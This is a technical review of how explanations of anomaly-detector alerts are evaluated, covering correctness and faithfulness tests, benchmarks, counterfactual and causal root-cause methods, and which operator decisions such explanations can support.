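Feng's labels are based on the debatable assumption that the abnormal features are the ones somebody altered. For example, closing the valve in an ordinary reading of a full tank produces the tank record, which would then be labeled {Valve}. But the record stands out only in the combination {Level, Pump, Valve}. A method that ranks the level first gets a hit rate of 0, even though draining the tank would make the record normal, as would opening the valve.

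Random changes are also unlike most real faults. A blocked pipe changes the flow, pressure and level together, in physically related ways. Altering features independently can favour methods that look for unusual single values, and Takeishi and Kawahara suspected that their own benchmark did this.

Keeping only the flagged records removes those in which the new value happened to be ordinary, where the label would be wrong. It also removes anomalies in features that the detector ignores. For those anomalies, an explanation can be faithful to the detector but wrong about the data, so removing them makes query-based methods look more correct about the data than they would in general. Feng's choice of datasets strengthens this bias, because both detectors had to reach an F1 score of at least 0.5 on each of them.

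An alert doesn't prove that the alteration caused it, either. The winter detector flags every reading at 25 degrees. Closing the valve in one of these readings produces a flagged record with the label {Valve}. SHAP would then score 0 for correctly reporting that the detector responded to temperature. Feng does not mention excluding records that the detectors had already flagged before the change. Excluding them would be an easy improvement.

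### Removing features and putting them back

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the anomaly score falls. *PROVEX* (2025) gives an example from computer security. Its detector represents a computer's activity as a graph in which each link is an event. In one attack, removing the link that showed a web server starting a command shell lowered the score by 78 per cent and cleared the alert. Removing a low-ranked link, a routine log entry, lowered the score by 3 per cent and left the alert in place.

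Removing either of two other high-ranked links also cleared the alert, lowering the score by 52 and 41 per cent. The three falls add up to 171 per cent, so they can't be shares of one score. The detector must be responding to the events in combination, and a test that removes one link at a time can't show which combination matters.

The usual deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the most important, and records the score at each step. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the record's own values in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion. Diop subtracts the deletion result from the insertion result, so the measure runs from −1 to 1 and random rankings average about 0.

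Suppose a score of 10 is the sum of 6 points for the valve, 3 for the level and 1 for the temperature. As shares of the original score, the steps are:

| Ranking | During deletion | Average | During insertion | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, level, temperature | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Temperature, level, valve | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.375 | −0.25 |

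The ranking in the top row is perfect but gets only 0.25. If all three features contributed equally, every ranking would get 0. If the valve alone produced the score, a perfect ranking would get 0.5 with three features and nearly 1 with hundreds. The highest possible result therefore depends on how the detector spreads its score over the features, so comparing results across detectors is risky.

The test also needs replacement values, so it has the same problem with baselines as Shapley values. If both level sensors read 9 and the median is 5, replacing one reading with the median makes the sensors disagree, and the score may go up.

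Even with fixed replacement values, reasonable measures can disagree about which explanation is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the named features are removed, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the named features are kept, and a smaller fall is better. Suppose a detector gives 6 points if either of two level sensors reads too high, and 4 points if the temperature is too high. All three are too high, so the score is 10. Removing both level sensors lowers the score by 6, while removing one level sensor and the temperature lowers it by only 4, so comprehensiveness favors naming both level sensors. Sufficiency favors naming one level sensor and the temperature, because keeping only those two leaves the score at 10, while keeping only the level sensors lowers it to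 6.

| Explanation | Score without the named feature | Score with only the named feature |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Temperature | 6 | 4 |

Temperature is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but the sensor is better by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies such reversals and treats them as a practical problem for developers and auditors who have to choose a measure. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another means little unless it specifies the measure.

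### WAND: an explanation that comes with the score

The detector in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, which Diop published in September 2026, is called WAND. It is a useful test case because SHAP, LIME and WAND's own explanation can all explain the same score. Leaving out a component for data with several clusters, WAND works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random directions, and add one direction along each feature.
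2. Project all the records onto each direction, and measure how far each record lies from the median. The unit is the median absolute deviation, a typical distance from the median that a few extreme records can hardly change.
3. Subtract the distance that the most extreme normal record should reach by chance, about 4 units for a thousand records, and keep only what is left over.
4. Average these excesses, with more weight on directions in which some record stands out strongly.

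WAND then gives feature $j$ the attribution

$$a_j=\sum_k\gamma_k\,|u_{k,j}|\,|x_j-m_j|$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the contribution of direction $k$ to the record's score, $u_{k,j}$ is the weight of the feature in that direction, and $x_j-m_j$ is the distance of the record's value from the feature's median. WAND has all these numbers once it has scored the record. Diop also tests a version that multiplies the slope of the score by the same distance from the median.

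To test correctness, Diop planted anomalies in three or six features of synthetic data with 50, 100 or 200 correlated features. Some anomalies were shifts in single features. Others broke a correlation, so each value was close to normal but the combination was extreme. Diop measured how often an abnormal feature gets a higher attribution than an irrelevant one. Random attributions would score 0.5. To test faithfulness, Diop ran the deletion and insertion tests on 33 real datasets, with medians as replacement values.

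| Explanation | Correctness, single-feature shifts | Correctness, broken correlations | Faithfulness | Extra queries per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, directions | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0 |
| WAND, slopes | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0 |
| SHAP on WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 | 9,745 |
| LIME on WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 600 |
| ECOD on itself | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 | 0 |
| Isolation forest on itself | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0 |

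The saving in queries is beyond dispute. SHAP took 230 milliseconds per explanation and WAND's directions took 0.04.

WAND's lead in faithfulness deserves more caution. Its attributions measure each feature from the median, and the test replaces each feature with the median, so the test suits WAND's explanations. Diop tried no other replacement values. SHAP might do better with different ones, but it would have to improve a lot to catch up, because WAND's directions were at least as faithful as SHAP on 85 per cent of the datasets.

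Broken correlations were hard for every method. WAND detected these anomalies well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its better explanation reached only 0.68. This may be because the explanation's formula multiplies by each feature's distance from the median, and in a broken correlation the features that matter are no farther from their medians than dozens of irrelevant ones.

ECOD's score is the sum of one term per feature, which grows as the record's value becomes rarer. Its explanation consists of those same terms, so it could hardly be more faithful, yet its result was only 0.290. Diop concludes that real anomalies are seldom abnormal in single features alone. That may be true, but it concerns how well ECOD detects anomalies, not whether the terms describe its score. The result is probably low because ECOD spreads its score over many features, which lowers the best possible result. Even a median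 value adds to the score, so deletion can't reduce it to zero.

To explain the isolation forest's scores, Diop followed the record's path through each tree and gave a vote to the feature at every cut, with the largest votes for the cuts nearest the root. This explanation comes straight from the forest's internals, but it did about as well as guessing on both tests. The forest picks the feature for each cut at random, so the largest vote in every tree goes to a feature chosen without regard to the record. The votes also don't reflect how many other records each cut removes, which is the informative part. ExIFFI, which Ozechi used on card transactions, does take this into account. Diop tested neither ExIFFI nor DIFFI, another method designed for isolation forests, so the result is evidence only against this way of reading the trees.

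### Both tests on the same recordings

Diop measured correctness on synthetic data and faithfulness on real data. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) measured both on recordings of an industrial wood planer. Their detector is an autoencoder that rebuilds a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. Annotators marked the seconds when they heard something wrong in 46 recordings, including some of broken, stuck and uneven boards.

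Elrashid and colleagues tested correctness by comparing the peaks of each explanation with the marked seconds. They tested faithfulness by replacing the highlighted parts with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which stands in for a normal sound, and running the detector again. Faithfulness is the fraction by which the error falls, so a drop from 10 to 4 gives 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

The methods ranked differently on faithfulness than on locating the marked seconds. Plain gradients located those seconds well, with an F-score of up to 0.63. Integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP were more faithful but less precise about the time. Someone inspecting the planer would therefore have reason to choose plain gradients, while someone checking the autoencoder would have reason to choose one of the other two.

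A simple map of the reconstruction error did best over the two tests combined, but the faithfulness test favours it. The map highlights where the reconstruction differs most from the input, and the test pastes the reconstruction into those places. In one version of the test, Elrashid and colleagues replaced only segments that overlapped with the annotators' marks, so that version also measures correctness. If the autoencoder were responding to background noise outside the marked seconds, an explanation that revealed this would get no credit.

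They also compared two ways of training the autoencoder. Hiding 30 per cent of each spectrogram during training gave explanations that did better on both tests, but the average AUC for detection fell from 0.885 to 0.864. That fall is smaller than the variation between training runs, so detection may not have got worse. The comparison does show that choosing a detector by its AUC alone can lead to worse explanations.

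### When the labels mark the cause

Planted changes are artificial, so some researchers take their labels from real systems. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) broke parts of a working cloud storage system. They disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network and killed software processes, while recording 171 measurements every minute for 18 hours. The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 215 such recordings, 83 of them without any failure. The labels mark the measurements that belong to the broken component.

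Stanzione and colleagues took three of the best detectors and ranked the measurements by how much each contributed to the anomaly score. They graded the rankings with NDCG, which is higher when labelled measurements are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Failure | Labelled measurements, on average | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
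| Several disks at once | 12 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Processes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Processes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

None of the three was clearly better than a random ranking. The figures near the bottom are higher mostly because more measurements are labelled there, which also raises the random ranking's score.

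An engineer couldn't rely on the largest contributions to find the broken disk. But the result doesn't show that the contributions are unfaithful, or wrong about which measurements are abnormal. When a server drops out, the other servers take over its work, so their measurements become abnormal too. Those measurements have no label because nobody broke those servers. The benchmark tests whether a ranking finds the cause, which is harder than finding what is abnormal. Stanzione and colleagues tested only the detectors' own contributions, so SHAP and the data-only methods might do better.

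The study also tested five large language models, with each recording presented as a set of plots, a table of statistics or a written description. Given a single prompt and no examples, the models correctly identified an affected measurement in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases.

Jadhav and colleagues looked for the cause in auditors' reports. Checking thousands of reports by hand would take too long, so they built the reference explanations automatically:

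1. Two language models label each sentence of the report, and only sentences that both consider critical of the accounts count.
2. A program matches the words of each sentence to categories in XBRL, a standard vocabulary for financial reporting.
3. Each category becomes one of the 42 financial variables in the data. If there is no exact match, the program moves up to a broader category.

One auditor complained that a company had not worked out what it owed in disputed income tax and sales tax. The program matched this to sales tax payable, which isn't among the 42 variables, so it used the broader category of total current liabilities instead. A method that named a more specific liability would have been marked wrong.

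The test began with 20 companies that a regression model had flagged in the 2014 accounts, but only seven were scored. Jadhav and colleagues dropped a company if the two models did not agree on any critical sentence, or if none of the five methods named any variable in the reference. The second rule removes cases in which every method failed, so the averages are too high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
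|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest paths | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Conditions that isolate the record | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The references for the seven companies contain 34 variables in total, or about five each. Picking five of the 42 variables at random would give a precision and recall of about 0.12, so SHAP and LIME did no better than chance. The isolation forest paths did about twice as well, but with seven companies this is only a few correct variables. The paths were more useful here than in Diop's test, perhaps because Jadhav and colleagues summarised them with eight statistics, including how much each cut reduced the number of remaining records.

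We should expect low scores if the cause of a misstatement need not look abnormal. Another auditor in the same collection objected that a company had made no provision for unpaid sales tax. The accounts are wrong because they omit that amount, and the total without it may look ordinary.

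## From a list of features to a decision

Someone who receives an alert needs to know where to look, what a normal record would look like, what caused the deviation and whether to believe the alert. A list of abnormal features helps them decide where to look but does little to answer the other questions.

*PIXAL* (2022) reports interviews with analysts who work with anomaly detectors. None felt comfortable passing on a detector's output without inspecting it. They also found it hard to write reports for decision makers, who want explanations in business terms rather than probabilities and p-values.

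### What each form of explanation supplies

The table below compares seven forms of explanation for the water tank record. All but the last row follow Feng's comparison.

| Form | Explanation of the tank record | Where to look | What normal would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature subset | Level, pump, valve | Three features, in no order | Nothing |
| Weights (COIN, ATON) | Valve 0.4, level 0.3, pump 0.2, temperature 0.1 | The valve first | Nothing |
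| SHAP | The same numbers, with directions | The features that raise the detector's output | Nothing |
| LIME | The same, with conditions such as "level above 10" | The same | A hint, such as a lower level |
| Anchor | Level above 10, pump on, valve closed → flagged | A combination that is enough for an alert | One of the three should change, but not which |
| PAR | Level above 10, pump on → valve open | The valve, given the other two | An open valve |
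| Counterfactual | The same record with the valve open | Whatever changed | A whole record that the detector accepts |

None of these forms identifies the cause, because a stuck valve, a broken level sensor and an operator who forgot to switch off the pump can each produce this record.

Feng asked 30 people who regularly used anomaly detection at work, for example in predictive maintenance or network security, which form they found most useful. They saw the tank example in six forms, without the counterfactual, and 24 of them ranked the PAR first. The PAR had an average rank of 1.4, followed by the anchor at 2.3, LIME at 3.8, COIN's weights and SHAP both at 4.1, and the bare feature subset at 5.3. Their main reasons were that rules are easier to understand and that a PAR points to a suspect feature.

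Feng told participants to assume that every explanation was accurate and didn't ask them to diagnose a fault, so the study measured only preference. The example also suits PARs because its rule follows from how the tank works. The four-condition rule that Feng found on a real testbed might have ranked lower. Participants also read, beside the PAR, that a record breaking the rule "is classified as an anomaly". This is a claim about the detector, but PARs are produced without using the detector.

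### Do people decide better?

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) measured the decisions people made when they used groups of features, such as packet counts or payload information, to classify network events as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. An assistant suggested which groups to look at for each alert. Data from real security analysts is scarce, so the assistant learned from simulated analysts, programs rewarded for classifying events correctly and confidently.

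Thirteen people who were not security analysts did the task with and without help. When the assistant made its suggestions once, at the start, accuracy rose by 21.1 per cent and the time per alert fell by 24 per cent. Exchanging suggestions over several rounds gave mixed results.

This result is encouraging for showing analysts fewer features, but it doesn't test outlying aspect mining. The assistant chose features that had helped distinguish kinds of traffic, which may not be the ones in which a record is most unusual. It also displayed SHAP values as evidence for and against each kind of traffic, so the choice of features may not fully explain the result.

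*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment with fraud analysts, and its controls are worth copying. Besides real explanations, analysts saw random ones in one condition and irrelevant ones in another. If people do as well with these as with real explanations, the benefit comes from seeing an explanation, whatever its content. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and the experiment counted the extra time.

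### Revealing one feature at a time

*Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* proposes showing the analyst one feature, then another, until the analyst has seen enough to decide. A good order is one that convinces the analyst of a true anomaly early. For features in the order $e_1, e_2, \dots$, the measure of quality is the minimum feature prefix:

$$\mathrm{MFP}=\min\{\,i : P(\text{normal}\mid x_{e_1},\dots,x_{e_i})\le\tau\,\}$$

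This is the number of features the analyst has to see before the probability that the record is normal falls to $\tau$.

The paper tests four ways of choosing the order, all based on the detector's own density. The 1,000 made-up tank readings from the discussion of PARs show how the four ways differ. The level is above 10 in 40 per cent of the readings, the pump is on in 50 per cent and the valve is closed in 60 per cent. The level is above 10 with the pump on in 20 per cent, and with the valve closed in 10 per cent. The pump is on with the valve closed in 25.2 per cent, and all three conditions hold in 0.2 per cent.

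| Method | Rule for choosing the order | Order for the tank record |
|---|---|---|
| Independent marginal | Rarest single value first | Level, pump, valve |
| Sequential marginal | Add the feature that makes the revealed combination rarest | Level, valve, pump |
| Independent dropout | Start with the feature whose removal makes the rest most common | Level, valve, pump |
| Sequential dropout | Remove features one after another, each time leaving the most common remainder | Level, pump, valve |

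An operator probably needs all three features, whatever their order, because even a high level with a closed valve occurs in a tenth of the readings. The order would matter more if the record had 50 other features and the method ranked some of them ahead of these three.

The marginal methods use a simple model of the analyst, who assumes that an anomaly is equally likely to take any value, so the rarer the revealed values are among normal records, the stronger the evidence of an anomaly. Numeric features must share a common scale for this to work, since changing a feature's units could otherwise move it to the front of the list.

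To test the methods on a large scale, the researchers replaced the analyst with random forests trained on the true labels, one for each subset of features. They built over 10,000 test sets from seven datasets with 3 to 11 features and averaged the results for $\tau$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All four methods beat a random order. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than the dropout methods and were significantly better on four datasets. On a set of 620,000 web connections with 41 features, they needed to reveal only about one feature per attack.

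Sequential methods take combinations of features into account, but with this detector they did hardly any better than independent ones, probably because one feature was usually enough. When the researchers replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the sequential marginal method often beat the independent one, and its feature order was nearly the best possible on all but one dataset. Combinations may therefore matter more with a better detector.

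A simulated analyst trained on labelled anomalies has information that a person facing a new kind of fault lacks. The minimum feature prefix also counts only true anomalies. An analyst who stops reading as soon as one feature looks alarming will also stop early on false alarms, and the measure does not penalise this.

The order depends on the detector, so it can also mislead an operator when the detector is wrong. For example, the winter detector would put temperature first and the level, pump and valve last.

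### What would a normal record look like?

A PAR gives the normal value of one feature. For example, Feng's rule for one sensor on the water-treatment testbed was that the reading should lie between 8.21 and 8.84. A counterfactual instead gives a whole altered record that the detector would classify as normal.

Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, search for such records with an autoencoder. The usual method starts from the flagged record $x$ and changes it in small steps to reduce

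$$s(x')+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

where $s$ is the anomaly score of the altered record $x'$, and $d$ is its distance from the original. The autoencoder's slopes show which way to change each value.

If the search can change every signal, it tends to spread the correction over all of them, which hides the fault. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore change only the signals that the autoencoder reconstructs badly for most of the time window. The search then depends on the reconstruction errors, which can be large for normal signals too.

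They tested this on a rig with a pump, valves and a water tank, which records eight signals, and on 11 signals from a truck:

| Data | Signals the search may change | Counterfactuals the detector accepts | Share of signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water rig | All | 72% | 100% |
| Water rig | Selected | 67% | 16% |
| Truck | All | 93% | 99% |
| Truck | Selected | 99% | 17% |

In one example from the truck, a signal had gone flat. The counterfactual made it follow another signal again, as it does in normal data, so an engineer could conclude that the sensor was broken. In an example from the rig, the counterfactual reduced the vibration at two sensors. The fault was an unbalanced rotor, but only someone who knows that unbalanced rotors vibrate could have worked that out.

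A record can have several counterfactuals. Opening the valve, stopping the pump or draining the tank would each make the tank record normal, and a search that returns only one of these omits the others. A counterfactual also reflects the detector's mistakes, so the one for the winter detector would have cooler water and a valve that is still closed.

### An abnormal feature need not be the cause

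One fault can disturb many measurements, as happened in tests by Stanzione and colleagues when working servers took over from a broken one. Finding the cause requires knowing which measurements influence which others.

Suppose three online services run in sequence and each takes about 100 milliseconds, so they normally finish after 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds. One day they finish after 100, 700 and 800. The last two finish times are both 500 milliseconds late, so a search for abnormal features will return both. But the third service took its usual 100 milliseconds and finished late only because the second was slow.

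*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a method called SIREN. It predicts each variable from its direct causes and treats the part it can't predict as that variable's own noise. In the example, only the second service has unusual noise. SIREN then divides the abnormality of a chosen final measurement, such as the total delay, among these noise terms.

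SIREN explains outliers with a version of integrated gradients. "Score" here has its statistical meaning, the slope of the logarithm of the density, which a neural network estimates. Once trained, SIREN needs no stored data to explain a new outlier.

Nguyen and colleagues compared it with other causal methods and with simply ranking variables by how far each lies from its own average. A perfect ranking of the causes would get 100:

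| Simulated faults | SIREN | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks of 50 to 100 variables | 85.0 | 41.6 |
| Delays in an online shop's cloud services | 92.1 | 43.8 |
| Delays in a supply chain, top-ranked cause only | 92.7 | 53.5 |

The large gap suggests that causal knowledge matters more than the details of SIREN, since an older causal method based on Shapley values did just as well on the cloud services, scoring 92.2. But these were simulations in which the method could use the right causal structure. Real plants and companies seldom have a complete diagram of what influences what.

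Even when an explanation names the right feature, it leaves open whether the recorded value is correct. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish a measurement error, where the system behaved normally but the recorded value is wrong, from a change in the mechanism that produced the value. An engineer might replace a sensor after a measurement error but shut down the plant after a change in the mechanism.

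Suhr and colleagues give each variable a true value and a recorded one. A change in the true value affects everything downstream, while a recording error changes only the recorded value. Suppose a pump determines the water level in a tank, the level determines the pressure at the bottom, and the level sensor reads far higher than the pump's activity can explain. If the pressure is also high, the tank really is full, and water must be getting in some other way.

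If the pressure is ordinary, the level reading is inconsistent with both the pump and the pressure. A faulty level sensor would explain both inconsistencies. If the sensor is working, two separate mechanisms must have changed at once. If each kind of fault has a probability of 1 in 100, the two changes together have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The CALI algorithm makes this comparison for each record. It estimates the fault probabilities from the data and adds a fault only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for assuming another one.

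Some cases can't be settled with any amount of data. If the pressure influences nothing else in the data, a wrong pressure reading looks the same as a real change in pressure.

Among 5,000 New York taxi trips, CALI found one with a recorded distance of 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes, for a fare of $2.50. The pick-up and drop-off points were almost identical, so the recorded distance was clearly wrong. Another trip covered 1.8 miles and cost $52. CALI classified this as a changed mechanism, which was correct because trips to and from Kennedy airport have a flat fare. Even a correct diagnosis of this kind can therefore describe a harmless record.

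SIREN and CALI both need a causal graph, a loop-free diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Both assume that no hidden variable influences several of the recorded ones, and SIREN requires the noise terms to be independent. CALI can use a graph that another algorithm has learned from the data, but it is then less accurate. On a physical test bench with moderate faults, it placed 90 per cent of the true causes at the top of its ranking when it had the correct graph. With strong faults and a learned graph, it did worse than Shapley values on an autoencoder, which use no causal knowledge.

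A controller that switches the pump according to the level sensor would cause problems for both methods, because the pump and the level would influence each other in a loop. A wrong reading would also change how much water actually enters the tank, while CALI assumes that recording errors have no such effects.

### When the model is at fault

The cause of an alert can also lie in the model. Idé and Abe describe a case from an office building in India, where a commercial tool predicted energy use every hour from the weather, the time and the day of the week. Before starting, they asked ten professionals in interviews what they wanted explained. One priority was diagnosing past anomalies, to help plan improvements to the building.

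In a month of data, a building's energy use differed sharply from the prediction on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. Likelihood compensation, which looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would make the observation likely, pointed to the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday. The building had used energy as it would on a weekend, and 2 and 19 October turned out to be national holidays.

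Idé and Abe concluded that the equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked a holiday calendar. Scoring each input by its distance from the average mostly picked up changes in the weather, and LIME showed the same weekly pattern throughout the month. Idé and Abe report that the professionals highly appreciated the finding, but nobody measured whether it improved their decisions.

Holidays did not appear in the explanation because the model had no input for them, so somebody had to recognise the dates as holidays. A data-only method that compared energy use with the day of the week might have led to the same observation about weekends. But to conclude that the model was at fault, an engineer also needed to know which inputs it had.

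*PROVEX* directly examines the detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph of events. The detector flags events whose type it predicts badly. In the log of an attack staged for a US defence research programme, 10,833 of 118,635 events exceeded the per-event threshold, far too many for an analyst to read.

The system selects up to 25 of the worst-predicted events in each 15-minute window and looks for the links that most affect the detector's output. One tool does this for the whole window and another for individual events. A third tries many random selections of links, which helps when several explanations fit equally well. For the attack, the web server starting a command shell came first, followed by the shell writing a file and contacting an outside address. Unlike a list of high scores, these links give an analyst a readable account of the attack.

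Removing the selected links lowered the detector's output by 0.82 on average, while keeping only those links lowered it by 0.15, so the explanations were largely faithful. Generating them took 3 to 5 seconds per event and tens of seconds per alert. The researchers have not built the planned screen for analysts or run a formal user study, so the claim that the system improves analysts' trust and speed is untested.

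### Explanations for false alarms

*PROVEX* also describes a window in which the detector flagged rare but harmless maintenance work. The explanation correctly named the events behind the alert, and the researchers warn that this could make a false alarm look justified. An experienced analyst might recognise the maintenance and see the detector's mistake, but a less experienced one might investigate.

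Every record has a most unusual subset of features, so a search that always returns one will produce an explanation even for a false alarm. Counterfactuals have the same weakness. On the water rig, 36 per cent of the alerts that Srinivasan and colleagues explained were false. The search found a counterfactual that the detector accepted for 68 per cent of the true anomalies and the same share of the false alarms, so finding one was no evidence that the alert was right.

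An alert that breaks none of the PARs may be a false alarm, according to Feng, so finding no rule can be a useful warning. The strength of this warning depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Features | True anomalies that break a rule | False alarms that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| thyroid | 6 | 82% | 25% |
| shuttle | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| magic | 10 | 79% | 23% |
| cardio | 21 | 100% | 100% |
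| satellite | 36 | 100% | 87% |
| Average of all datasets | 17 | 91% | 73% |

Suppose an analyst has 100 alerts, half of them false, and the average rates apply. About 18 alerts will break no rule, and 13 or 14 of those will be false. The other 82 will break a rule, and about 45 per cent of them will still be false. The analyst therefore has reason to doubt an alert that breaks no rule.

An analyst who dismissed every alert that broke no rule would miss 9 per cent of the true anomalies. This policy would have missed none in the shuttle data but a fifth of them in the magic data. It would have dismissed no alerts in the cardio data, where every alert broke a rule.

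### Which actions a data-only explanation can support

| Action | What the person needs to know | Is a data-only explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the machine, claim or account | Where the record is unusual | Yes |
| Replace a sensor or repair a part | What caused the deviation | No, it takes an inspection or causal knowledge |
| Retrain the detector or add an input | What the detector responds to and what it lacks | No |
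| Change the threshold | Which true and false alarms the change would affect, and why they score as they do | No |
| Dismiss an alert without an inspection | Whether the detector had a harmless reason | No |

Data-only explanations are well suited to guiding inspections because the inspector can check them. If an operator inspects the tank because the explanation lists {Level, Pump, Valve} and finds nothing wrong there, the result is one wasted visit.

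Changing the detector is riskier. An engineer who took {Level, Pump, Valve} to be the features that triggered the winter detector might see no need to retrain it. Raising its threshold would stop the false alarms in summer, but it would also suppress the alert about the full tank, which the detector had raised only because the water was warm.

Dismissing an alert can do more harm than inspecting the tank, even though both decisions concern a single record. Suppose a data-only explanation lists a temperature of 28 degrees, and the operator knows the weather is hot. The detector may have responded to a slight change in pressure that the explanation left out. If the operator dismisses the alert because of the weather, nobody will check the pressure.

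An operator who inspects the tank and finds nothing wrong can close the alert without knowing anything about the detector. But someone has to find out what triggered the false alarm to keep it from happening again.
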